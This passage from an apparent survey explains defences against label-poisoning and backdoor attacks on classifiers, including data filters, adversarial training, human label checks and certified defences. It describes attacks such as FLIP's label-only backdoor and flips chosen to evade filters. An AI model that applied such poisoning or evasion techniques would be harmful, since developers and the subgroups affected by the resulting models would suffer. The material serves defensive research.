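TRIM did better here than the artificial example would suggest, given that poisoned photographs outnumbered clean ones two to one. Correctly labelled faces outside the cluster pushed the small model's predictions the other way, which kept it from fully fitting the poison, and many poisoned photographs therefore probably still had a high loss. The cluster in the last row clearly wasn't protected, but the rise there from 24 to 26 points is too small to show that TRIM did harm, because each cluster had only about 40 test photographs and one extra mistake would account for it.

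The results were just as uneven at a poisoning rate of 1. Averaged over four clusters, TRIM reduced the damage from 19 to 14 points and SEVER reduced it to 9, but TRIM left the damage to one cluster unchanged at 18 points. On film reviews at a rate of 2, TRIM did not change the damage to the small model and reduced the damage to the large one by only about 8 per cent.

The next table gives the results of the backdoor defences on the worst-hit cluster of each dataset, at a poisoning rate of 1 for faces and 2 for film reviews.

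| Data and defence | Poison found | Training data removed | Damage before | Damage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2 | 18.8 |
| Faces, spectral signatures | 45.0% | 15% | 22.2 | 29.0 |
| Reviews, activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6 | 47.7 |
| Reviews, spectral signatures | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6 | 51.7 |

On the face data, activation clustering removed all of the roughly 40 poisoned photographs, but it deleted about 1,800 photographs in total. Accuracy outside the targeted cluster fell by 3.8 points. Since no poison was left, the remaining damage inside the cluster probably came from losing so much clean data. Deleting 15 per cent of the film reviews at random would have removed about 15 per cent of the poison, and spectral signatures did slightly worse than that.

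### Training against simulated attacks

FLORAL, a method from Bal and colleagues, doesn't filter the data. It trains a support vector machine while a simulated attacker keeps flipping labels, so that the classifier learns not to rely too much on any one of them. The classifier decides between labels $+1$ and $-1$ by the sign of

$$\sum_j\lambda_j\,y_j\,K(x,x_j)+b,$$

where $K$ measures how similar two examples are, $b$ is a constant, and $\lambda_j$ says how much training example $j$ counts.

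Bal and colleagues treat training as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The model moves first, and the attacker sees its values of $\lambda$. The attacker then tries to flip the $k$ labels with the largest total $\lambda$, which are the influential ones. The model adjusts to the new labels, minimising its usual training objective. An attacker who used the model's loss would choose points far on the wrong side of the boundary instead of influential ones.

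In each round, the attacker takes the $B$ training examples with the highest $\lambda$ and flips the labels of $k$ of them at random, which gives labels $\tilde y$. The model then takes one training step:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\Pi\big[\lambda-\eta(\tilde Q\lambda-\mathbf 1)\big],\qquad \tilde Q_{ij}=\tilde y_i\,\tilde y_j\,K(x_i,x_j).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\mathbf 1$ is a list of ones, and $\Pi$ moves the result to the nearest values that a support vector machine allows. The next round starts again from the recorded labels. In the experiments, $B$ was twice $k$, and $k$ was between 1 and 25 per cent of the training set.

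If the recorded labels already contain poison, some of the simulated flips restore correct labels. On artificial data forming two interlocking moons, they corrected 25 to 35 per cent of the poisoned labels. With 15 per cent of labels poisoned, FLORAL's final accuracy was 91.7 per cent, compared with 82.3 per cent for an ordinary support vector machine. With 25 per cent poisoned, the figures were 76.8 and 71.7 per cent. On clean data, the two methods were almost equally accurate.

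The gain was much smaller on film reviews. With 40 per cent of labels flipped, FLORAL scored 86.4 per cent, the undefended support vector machine 85.8 per cent, and RoBERTa, a language model trained directly on the poisoned labels, 77.2 per cent. Nearly all of FLORAL's lead over RoBERTa therefore came from using a support vector machine on features that RoBERTa had extracted. Those features seem to come from a version of RoBERTa trained on correct labels, which a developer with only poisoned data wouldn't have.

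Bal and colleagues prove that training converges to the game's equilibrium if it starts close enough and takes small enough steps, but their proof doesn't bound the error on new data. They warn that the defence may work less well against attacks unlike the simulated one, and they measure overall accuracy, not damage to subgroups. In a compact subgroup where most labels are wrong, correcting a third of the wrong labels could still leave most labels wrong.

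### Checking labels with features that never saw them

A model that has learned wrong labels is a poor tool for finding them. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) measures this weakness using FLIP, an attack that plants a backdoor by changing only labels. The attacker flips 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels. In one version, the trained model then classifies 99.7 per cent of trucks as deer when the trigger is present. FLIP isn't a subgroup attack, because it needs a trigger, but the developer's task is similar in that they must find a small number of carefully chosen wrong labels without any trusted data.

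The researchers kept the method of checking the same and changed only the features it used. One method scores each image by the share of its 20 nearest neighbours that have a different label. The area under the ROC curve measures how well these scores separate flipped labels from correct ones. For an attack that makes the model classify dogs as cats, it was 0.546 with features from the poisoned model, barely better than guessing. It was 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image network that had never seen these labels. Features from a network with the same design as the poisoned model, but trained on correct labels, reached 0.995. The poisoned model's features therefore worked poorly because it had learned the wrong labels, not because its design was unsuitable.

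Their best method compares each image with the average of each class. If $f_i$ is the image's list of features, $\tilde y_i$ its recorded label and $\mu_c$ the average for images labelled $c$, the score is

$$\max_c\, f_i^{\top}\mu_c-f_i^{\top}\mu_{\tilde y_i}.$$

The score is high if the image resembles another class more than the one on its label. Dey and Islam recompute each average without the 20 per cent of its images furthest from it, to limit the influence of wrong labels.

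The table shows how many correctly labelled images each method would delete to catch 90 per cent of the flipped labels. The other three methods use the poisoned model.

| Method | Trucks as deer | Dogs as cats |
|---|---|---|
| Class averages, DINOv2 features | 69 | 2,082 |
| Loss | 14,382 | 29,393 |
| Activation clustering | 8,630 | 23,617 |
| Spectral signatures | 11,145 | Not reached |

Using the DINOv2 features didn't help activation clustering or spectral signatures. Both methods look for unusual structure among images with the same label, and in a label-only attack that structure arises when the poisoned model learns the trigger.

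### What retraining added

Dey and Islam also retrained the model on the images that each filter kept. The table below includes SPECTRE, a refinement of spectral signatures that the FLIP paper had recommended.

| Attack and filter | Images deleted | Accuracy on ordinary images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks as deer, no filter | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Trucks as deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
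| Trucks as deer, class averages | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dogs as cats, no filter | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dogs as cats, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dogs as cats, class averages | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

Checking labels against class averages removed the truck attack completely but only weakened the dog attack. After the check, the model still classified triggered dogs as cats more often than a model trained on correct labels, which does so about 6 per cent of the time.

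Retraining also showed that a filter with a better detection score can give less protection. In the dog attack, Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, had a slightly larger area under the curve than class averages (0.959 against 0.951). But when each method deleted the same number of images, attack success was 67.3 per cent with Confident Learning and 25.7 per cent with class averages. This is possible because the area under the curve depends on the ranking of all 50,000 images, while a filter deletes only the few per cent that look most suspicious.

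An attacker who knew about the class-average check could choose flips that it would miss. In the dog attack, that check found only 1.4 per cent of such flips, while the simpler neighbour check found 58.5 per cent. Choosing flips to evade either check also weakened the attack. Its success rate was below about 30 per cent without any filter, and removing suspicious images lowered it by only 4 or 5 points. Finding more of the flips made little difference. One filter caught 45 per cent and another 28 per cent, yet attack success after retraining differed by only about two points.

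The study used one dataset, one network design and one working trigger. DINOv2 is also unusually well suited to CIFAR-10, where labelling each test image by its nearest neighbours in DINOv2's features is 96.3 per cent accurate. Dey and Islam warn that DINOv2 may do much worse on medical scans or satellite images.

Better features alone wouldn't make the neighbour check work against a heavy subgroup attack. In the dog attack, about 1,400 of the 5,000 dogs had flipped labels, so most dogs still had the right one. At a poisoning rate of 2, however, two-thirds of the labels in the subgroup are wrong, so even with perfect features, most of a poisoned example's neighbours would share its wrong label. Comparing examples with class averages might work better, because a subgroup of 100 images hardly changes the average of a class of 5,000, and a truck labelled "ship" would still look like the other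 trucks. This approach is untested, and it would presumably fail for an unusual subgroup that resembles another class more than its own.

### Whether filters discard minority groups

A filter can treat a small group's correct labels as errors even without an attack. Suppose eight correctly labelled examples lie among others with the opposite label, and a developer uses nearest-neighbour relabelling with $k=20$ and $\eta=0.5$. At most 7 of each example's 20 neighbours can share its label, so the method changes all eight labels. A larger $k$, which helped against heavy poisoning, could also cause the method to relabel larger groups.

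In CIFAR-10, Dey and Islam similarly counted 265 dogs for which at least half of the nearest neighbours were cats. They were interested in these images because an attacker could label them "cat" without the neighbour check flagging them. But a filter that deletes any image whose label differs from those of most of its neighbours would delete many of these dogs when they are correctly labelled.

Researchers have long known that filtering out wrong labels can also remove correctly labeled examples. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) says that a filter should avoid discarding "correctly labeled exceptions", although on its datasets keeping wrong labels did more harm than losing correct ones. According to *An Extensive Evaluation of Filtering Misclassified Instances in Supervised Classification Tasks* (2013), people who use filters assume that a large dataset can lose a few correct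 examples without harm. But those few examples could be most of a small group, even if losing them doesn't hurt average accuracy.

Two later papers warn of problems they don't measure. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) says that filtering might remove a minority group from the data entirely, and *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) suggests that cleaning may fail on rare examples when most of their few labels are wrong.

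*Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) measured a difference between groups for training methods designed to tolerate wrong labels, not for filters that delete data. It tested calibration, or how well a model's probabilities match the actual frequencies, on a version of CIFAR-10 with a 30 per cent minority. Calibration held up for the majority while fewer than 25 per cent of labels were wrong, but for the minority it was sensitive to label errors even at low rates.

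In *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues examined which records common error detectors flag in five datasets, and whether the flags are related to sex, race or age. Their main conclusion is the paper's title, but they studied data-quality problems in general, not poisoned labels. None of this work measures how many correct examples each group loses when a developer runs TRIM, SEVER or a similar defence against an attack. We have good reason to expect small groups to lose more, but we don't know how much more.

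Overall performance is a poor measure of whether a filter has helped. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) used three detectors to find wrong labels among 870,514 apps. All three flagged the same 7,598 apps, less than 1 per cent of the data, and neither deleting nor relabelling them improved the area under the ROC curve. Deleting every app that any detector flagged lowered the area by 0.0228. The paper explains that so few corrections could hardly change an overall score, and that the test labels also contained errors. A filter could therefore correct a small subgroup's labels, or delete the subgroup, with little effect on this score.

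### A small set checked by people

The impossibility theorem doesn't rule out using human judgement, such as a set of test cases that people have carefully labelled. Jagielski and colleagues don't estimate the cost of such a set, but a rough calculation is possible.

Suppose a model is normally 90 per cent accurate on a group, and the developer checks 30 cases and investigates if the model got at least 8 wrong. This would cause a false alarm less than 1 per cent of the time. The test would almost always detect an attack that cut accuracy to 50 per cent, and would detect a fall to 70 per cent about 72 per cent of the time. Testing twenty groups would require 600 labels. If three people checked each label and took two minutes each, that would be 60 hours of work, not counting the time spent finding the cases. Hiring doctors to read scans would cost far more than hiring people to recognise cars.

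Checking a sample of the training labels may take less work, because a subgroup attack concentrates wrong labels in one subgroup. At a poisoning rate of 1, half the subgroup's labels are wrong, and a random sample of 10 of them would contain at least three wrong labels about 95 per cent of the time. In an unpoisoned group with 5 per cent ordinary errors, the figure is only about 1 per cent. If a group's sample contained three or more wrong labels, the developer could have people check the rest of its labels. Since the poisoned examples in the basic attack are real cases with false labels, correcting them leaves the subgroup with more good training data than it had before the attack.

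Both checks work only if the developer examines the right groups, which may not match any recorded attribute. The developer could cluster the training data using features learned without the labels, then check 10 examples from each of 100 clusters, for a total of 1,000 labels. But the attacker's clusters may not match the developer's. If the attacked subgroup made up a third of one cluster and half of the subgroup's labels were poisoned, only a sixth of the cluster's labels would be poisoned. A sample of 10 would then contain three or more wrong labels only about a fifth of the time.

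People also have to be able to tell whether a label is right. Anyone can see that a photograph of a truck shouldn't be labelled "ship", but nobody can tell from a census record whether a person earned more than $50,000, or from a criminal record whether police later rearrested someone. In those cases the developer has to compare the labels with an independent source that the attacker couldn't change, such as tax or court records.

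## Defences with mathematical guarantees

The defences described so far stop some attacks and miss others, and a developer can't know in advance which kind they will face. A certified defence gives each prediction a number $r$, called its certificate, and a proof that the prediction would stay the same if an attacker changed up to $r$ training labels, no matter which ones they chose.

The developer can compute a certificate even if the stored labels are already poisoned, because the guarantee covers every set of labels within $r$ changes of the stored ones. If the attacker changed no more than $r$ labels, the correct labels are among those sets, so the poisoning did not change the certified prediction. The developer still has to judge how many labels an attacker could have changed.

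A prediction with a large certificate can be wrong. For example, if a spam filter classifies every email as legitimate regardless of its training labels, flipping those labels cannot change its predictions, but it misclassifies all spam. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at $r$ flips, the share of test cases that the model classifies correctly with a certificate of at least $r$.

Earlier guarantees usually limited a model's average error, so a small subgroup could still suffer most of that error. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) argue that a guarantee for each case is better for decisions about loans or parole. FLORAL, which trains against simulated label flips, provides neither kind of guarantee.

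### Randomised smoothing

A developer can flip each training label with probability $q$, train a model on the result and use it to classify a test case. The developer repeats this many times with new random flips and takes the majority answer. An attacker who flips a label beforehand changes only the odds for that label. With $q=0.4$, a label that would have been "spam" in 60 per cent of the random copies of the training set is "spam" in 40 per cent after the attack.

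One flip by the attacker can make any particular random copy at most $(1-q)/q$ times as likely, which is 1.5 times when $q=0.4$. If 1 per cent of the copies originally led to the minority answer, nine flips can raise that share to at most $0.01\times1.5^9\approx0.38$. The majority answer therefore stays the same. Rosenfeld and colleagues use a stronger bound. If $p$ is the majority's share, the answer can't change as long as

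$$r\le\frac{-\log\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\log\frac{1-q}{q}}.$$

With $p=0.99$ and $q=0.4$, this allows 19 flips. A slower calculation that works out the worst case exactly allows about twice as many.

More random flipping weakens each of the attacker's flips, but it also makes the models less accurate and the votes closer. With $q=0.1$, a majority of 99 per cent isn't enough to certify even one flip. Certifying 19 flips would require a minority share of about $2\times10^{-30}$, which no developer could measure by training models and counting their answers.

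Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid the repeated training by using a linear classifier fitted by least squares. With labels 0 and 1, its score for a test case is $\sum_i\alpha_i y_i$, and it predicts 1 if the score is at least 0.5. The weights $\alpha_i$ depend on the examples' features but not their labels, so randomly flipping labels changes only the $y_i$. The Chernoff bound then limits the probability that the score falls on the other side of 0.5. On most of their datasets, the method was not noticeably slower than classifying with a neural network. The features must come from other data or from a method that doesn't use the suspect labels.

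They tested the method on telling dogs from fish, with 1,800 training photographs. For more than 99 per cent of test photographs, an attacker could change an undefended model's answer with at most 23 flips. The smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3 per cent at 23 flips. On CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training labels, certified accuracy was 50 per cent at 175 flips. The defence can reduce ordinary accuracy. In telling handwritten 1s from 7s, the smoothed classifier was 94.5 per cent accurate, compared with 99.1 per cent for the undefended model.

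### Partition aggregation

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits the attacker's influence by splitting the training data into $k$ parts that don't overlap. The developer trains one model on each part, and the models vote on each test case. A flipped label is in only one part, so it can change at most one vote on each test case.

If that vote moves from the winning class to the runner-up, the lead shrinks by two. With $n_1$ votes for the winner and $n_2$ for the runner-up, the certificate is therefore

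$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}\right\rfloor,$$

or sometimes one less, depending on how the developer breaks ties. A vote of 700 to 300 tolerates about 200 flips, while a vote of 510 to 490 tolerates about 10. No certificate can exceed $k/2$, even if the vote is unanimous.

The proof requires that corrupting one part of the training data leaves the models trained on the other parts unchanged. The developer therefore sorts the images by pixel values, ignoring the labels, and assigns them to the parts in turn. Training must also be repeatable, with a fixed order of examples and fixed random numbers. The models can share features learned from all the images without using their labels, because an attacker who only flips labels can't affect those features.

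The table shows results for label flips on CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). Training time is the total on one graphics processor, excluding the time to learn the shared features.

| Data | Parts | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Flips at which certified accuracy is 50% | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 | 0.8 hours |
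| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 | 1.8 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 | 5.5 hours |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 80.8% | 95.6% | 485 | 3 hours |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 | 8 hours |
| GTSRB | 50 | 96.4% | 97.1% | 25 | 2.3 hours |
| GTSRB | 400 | 83.6% | 95.8% | 176 | 5.2 hours |

More parts give larger certificates but weaker individual models. Voting makes up for much of this weakness, so going from 50 to 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy by less than two points. The median certificate on CIFAR-10 was more than twice that of randomised smoothing, which used the same type of features.

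Adding examples is much harder to certify against than flipping labels. An attacker who adds examples controls images as well as labels, so each model has to learn from its own part of the collection alone, without shared features learned from the whole. With 50 parts, Levine and Feizi could certify half the CIFAR-10 test images against only nine added or removed examples, and ordinary accuracy was 70.2 per cent. With 1,000 parts, ordinary accuracy fell to 44.5 per cent. A certificate against nine changes wouldn't cover the most damaging CIFAR-10 attack of Jagielski and colleagues, which added about 144 examples at a poisoning rate of 1.

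### Exact certificates for very wide networks

Both methods give a guaranteed lower limit on the number of flips needed to change a prediction. The true number may be much higher, because partition aggregation assumes that one flip can change any model's vote. An exact certificate gives the true number, but computing it requires solving the attacker's two nested optimisation problems.

Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, solved this problem for extremely wide networks. As a network's layers become infinitely wide, training it with a suitable loss becomes equivalent to training a support vector machine. The machine's kernel, the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a training step on one example would change the network's output on another. Write $Q_{ti}$ for the kernel between test case $t$ and training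 example $i$. With labels $+1$ and $-1$, the prediction is the sign of

$$\sum_i\alpha_i\,y_i\,Q_{ti},$$

where training sets each $\alpha_i$ between 0 and a constant $C$.

Training a support vector machine is a convex problem, so a known set of equations and inequalities describes its solutions exactly. Sabanayagam and colleagues replaced the inner problem with these conditions, leaving one optimisation over the flipped labels and the trained model together. The remaining difficulty is that the problem multiplies unknown quantities by each other. For example, it contains $z_i=\alpha_i\tilde y_i$, where $\tilde y_i$ is the label after the attack. They replaced this product with conditions equivalent to

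$$|z_i|\le\alpha_i,\qquad \alpha_i+z_i\le C(1+\tilde y_i),\qquad \alpha_i-z_i\le C(1-\tilde y_i).$$

If $\tilde y_i=1$, these inequalities force $z_i=\alpha_i$, and if $\tilde y_i=-1$, they force $z_i=-\alpha_i$, so the reformulation is exact. Similar steps turn the whole problem into a mixed-integer linear programme, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Ordinary software can solve it, but the time can grow exponentially with the number of labels.

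The tests used small problems, mainly with graph neural networks, which classify items using their features and their links to other items. In one test, the networks classified scientific papers into two subjects using 20 labelled papers. With one label flipped, certified accuracy was 79.1 per cent for the best design and 22.7 per cent for a network that ignored the links. With four labels flipped, an attacker who could choose different flips for each paper could change every prediction.

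By contrast, when the attacker had to use the same flips against 50 test papers at once, more than 40 per cent of the predictions survived four flips under all the graph networks in the comparison. A collective certificate of this kind gives the largest number of predictions that one corrupted training set can change. It fits a subgroup attack better than the other certificates, which are calculated as if the attacker could poison the data afresh for each test case.

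The certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks. For a finite network whose narrowest layer has $w$ units, the output differs from the support vector machine's by at most a constant times $\ln w/\sqrt w$, with a probability that approaches one as $w$ grows. Increasing $w$ from 1,000 to a million makes this bound only about 16 times smaller.

### A faster exact method

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, April 2026) gives a much faster way to do the calculation. If $C$ is small enough, every $\alpha_i$ equals $C$ whatever the labels are. The prediction is then a weighted vote of the training examples, and the attacker's best strategy is to flip the labels that contribute most to the winning answer.

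Suppose the contributions are 4, 4, 3, 1, −1 and −1, which sum to 10. Flipping the first label turns a 4 into a −4 and lowers the total to 2, so the answer stays the same. Flipping the second as well lowers the total to −6 and changes the answer. The exact certificate is therefore one flip. Sorting and adding up the contributions takes little time even with 50,000 labels.

The method also improves the certificates for partition aggregation. It works out how many flips each part's model can withstand, then finds the fewest flips that could change enough votes to alter the result. Suppose ten models vote 7 to 3, ties go to the winning class, and changing any vote takes 20 flips. Counting votes alone certifies two flips. With the method, the certificate is 59, because the attacker has to change three votes, which takes 60 flips.

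With heavily regularised models on CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified a median of 219 label flips when they split the training data into 10 parts, and 173 with 1,000 parts. They conclude that strong guarantees don't require so many parts. This is true for these models, but with weak regularisation, more parts still gave larger certificates. Levine and Feizi had also already certified a median of 392 flips with 1,000 simpler models. Their measure was stricter because they took the median over all test images, while Mohgaonkar and colleagues included only images the model classified correctly.

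Their better argument against splitting the data comes from the results for models trained on all of it. On CIFAR-10, some images stayed certified at up to 1,000 flips, while a vote of 1,000 models can't certify more than 500 by the simple count. For 1s and 7s, a single model still had a certified accuracy of nearly 80 per cent when the best ensemble's had fallen to zero.

Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took about 5 seconds with 50 parts and almost 2 minutes with 500. Certifying 10,000 test images with 50 parts would therefore take about 14 hours. These networks are also infinitely wide, and they use features learned beforehand without labels. For tasks with more than two classes, the certificate is exact for a single model, but for an ensemble the method gives upper and lower limits, which were nearly equal in the tests.

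### Certificates for small subgroups

Certified accuracy is an average over the test set, so like ordinary accuracy it can hide a small subgroup's failure. None of the certification studies described here breaks it down by class or demographic group in its main results. We therefore don't know whether small groups get less protection, or how much less.

Partition aggregation is a particular concern. If a subgroup has 100 training examples and the developer splits the data into 1,000 parts, at least 900 of the models train on no examples from the subgroup and have to classify its members based on other examples. Suppose there are two classes, each of the other 100 models trains on one member of the subgroup, and all 100 classify the subgroup correctly. The majority vote then depends on how many of the 900 are right.

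| Correct models among the 900 | Votes for and against the correct class | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 900 to 100 | Correct, with a certificate of about 400 flips |
| 450 | 550 to 450 | Correct, with a certificate of about 50 flips |
| 200 | 300 to 700 | Wrong, with a certificate of about 200 flips |

A small subgroup can therefore get strong protection if it resembles the rest of its class. A subgroup that lies between two classes gets a narrow vote, and one that looks more like another class gets a wrong answer that is hard to change. Using fewer parts puts more of the subgroup's members in each part, but it also lowers the highest possible certificate.

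Graph data provides the closest evidence of what happens when labels are scarce. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, applied partition aggregation to a collection of scientific papers in seven classes. With 80 parts, the vote was right about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for one model trained on all the labels. With 281 parts, each would have had four labelled papers on average, so any given part would have lacked most of the classes.

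They recovered most of this loss, raising accuracy to around 80 per cent, by having each part generate extra labels. The method first spreads a part's few labels along the links between papers, then trains a model and adds its most confident predictions as labels. This happens separately in each part, so a flipped label still affects only one vote. But the method relies on linked papers usually belonging to the same class. A subgroup whose papers mostly link to other classes would probably get wrong extra labels, and Gosch and colleagues acknowledge that the method works less well where linked items tend to differ.

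Every test case already has its own certificate, so a developer could measure the protection for each subgroup with little extra work. The useful figure is the subgroup's certified accuracy at the number of label flips an attacker would need to corrupt most of its training labels. For a subgroup with 100 training examples, that is about 50 flips, fewer than the several hundred that would be a good result for the whole dataset.

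A collective certificate could answer the question more directly, by giving the largest number of a subgroup's predictions that an attacker with a stated budget could change. Sabanayagam and colleagues computed theirs for random test papers, but the same programme could use only members of one subgroup. The developer would still need to weigh the changes by how harmful they are, and the exact calculation is feasible only for small training sets.

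### Certificates and the impossibility theorem

Certificates are consistent with the impossibility theorem of Jagielski and colleagues, which concerns learners that classify each subgroup using only its own labels. If a subgroup has 100 correct labels, such a learner changes its prediction once an attacker flips 51 of them, so no valid certificate can exceed 50 flips. Partition aggregation can reach this limit. If the 100 examples are in 100 different parts and each model predicts the label of its one example from the subgroup, the vote is 100 to 0 and the certificate is 50 flips.

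Larger certificates are possible only if the prediction also depends on labels outside the subgroup. With 1,000 parts, half the CIFAR-10 test images had certificates of at least 392 flips. If some of those images belong to a subgroup with 300 training photographs, an attacker could flip every label in the subgroup without changing the predictions for those images. This is good protection if the photographs outside the subgroup lead to the correct prediction.

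But the same guarantee applies if the reversed labels are the true ones. If those 300 photographs were a real exception to the pattern around them, correct labels wouldn't be enough for the ensemble to learn it. In the most extreme example from Levine and Feizi, a special version of their method classified 95.5 per cent of 1s and 7s correctly and certified every correct answer against at least 5,952 flips out of 13,007 labels. A few hundred labels for an unusual way of writing a 7 couldn't have changed any of those answers, whether the labels were true or false.
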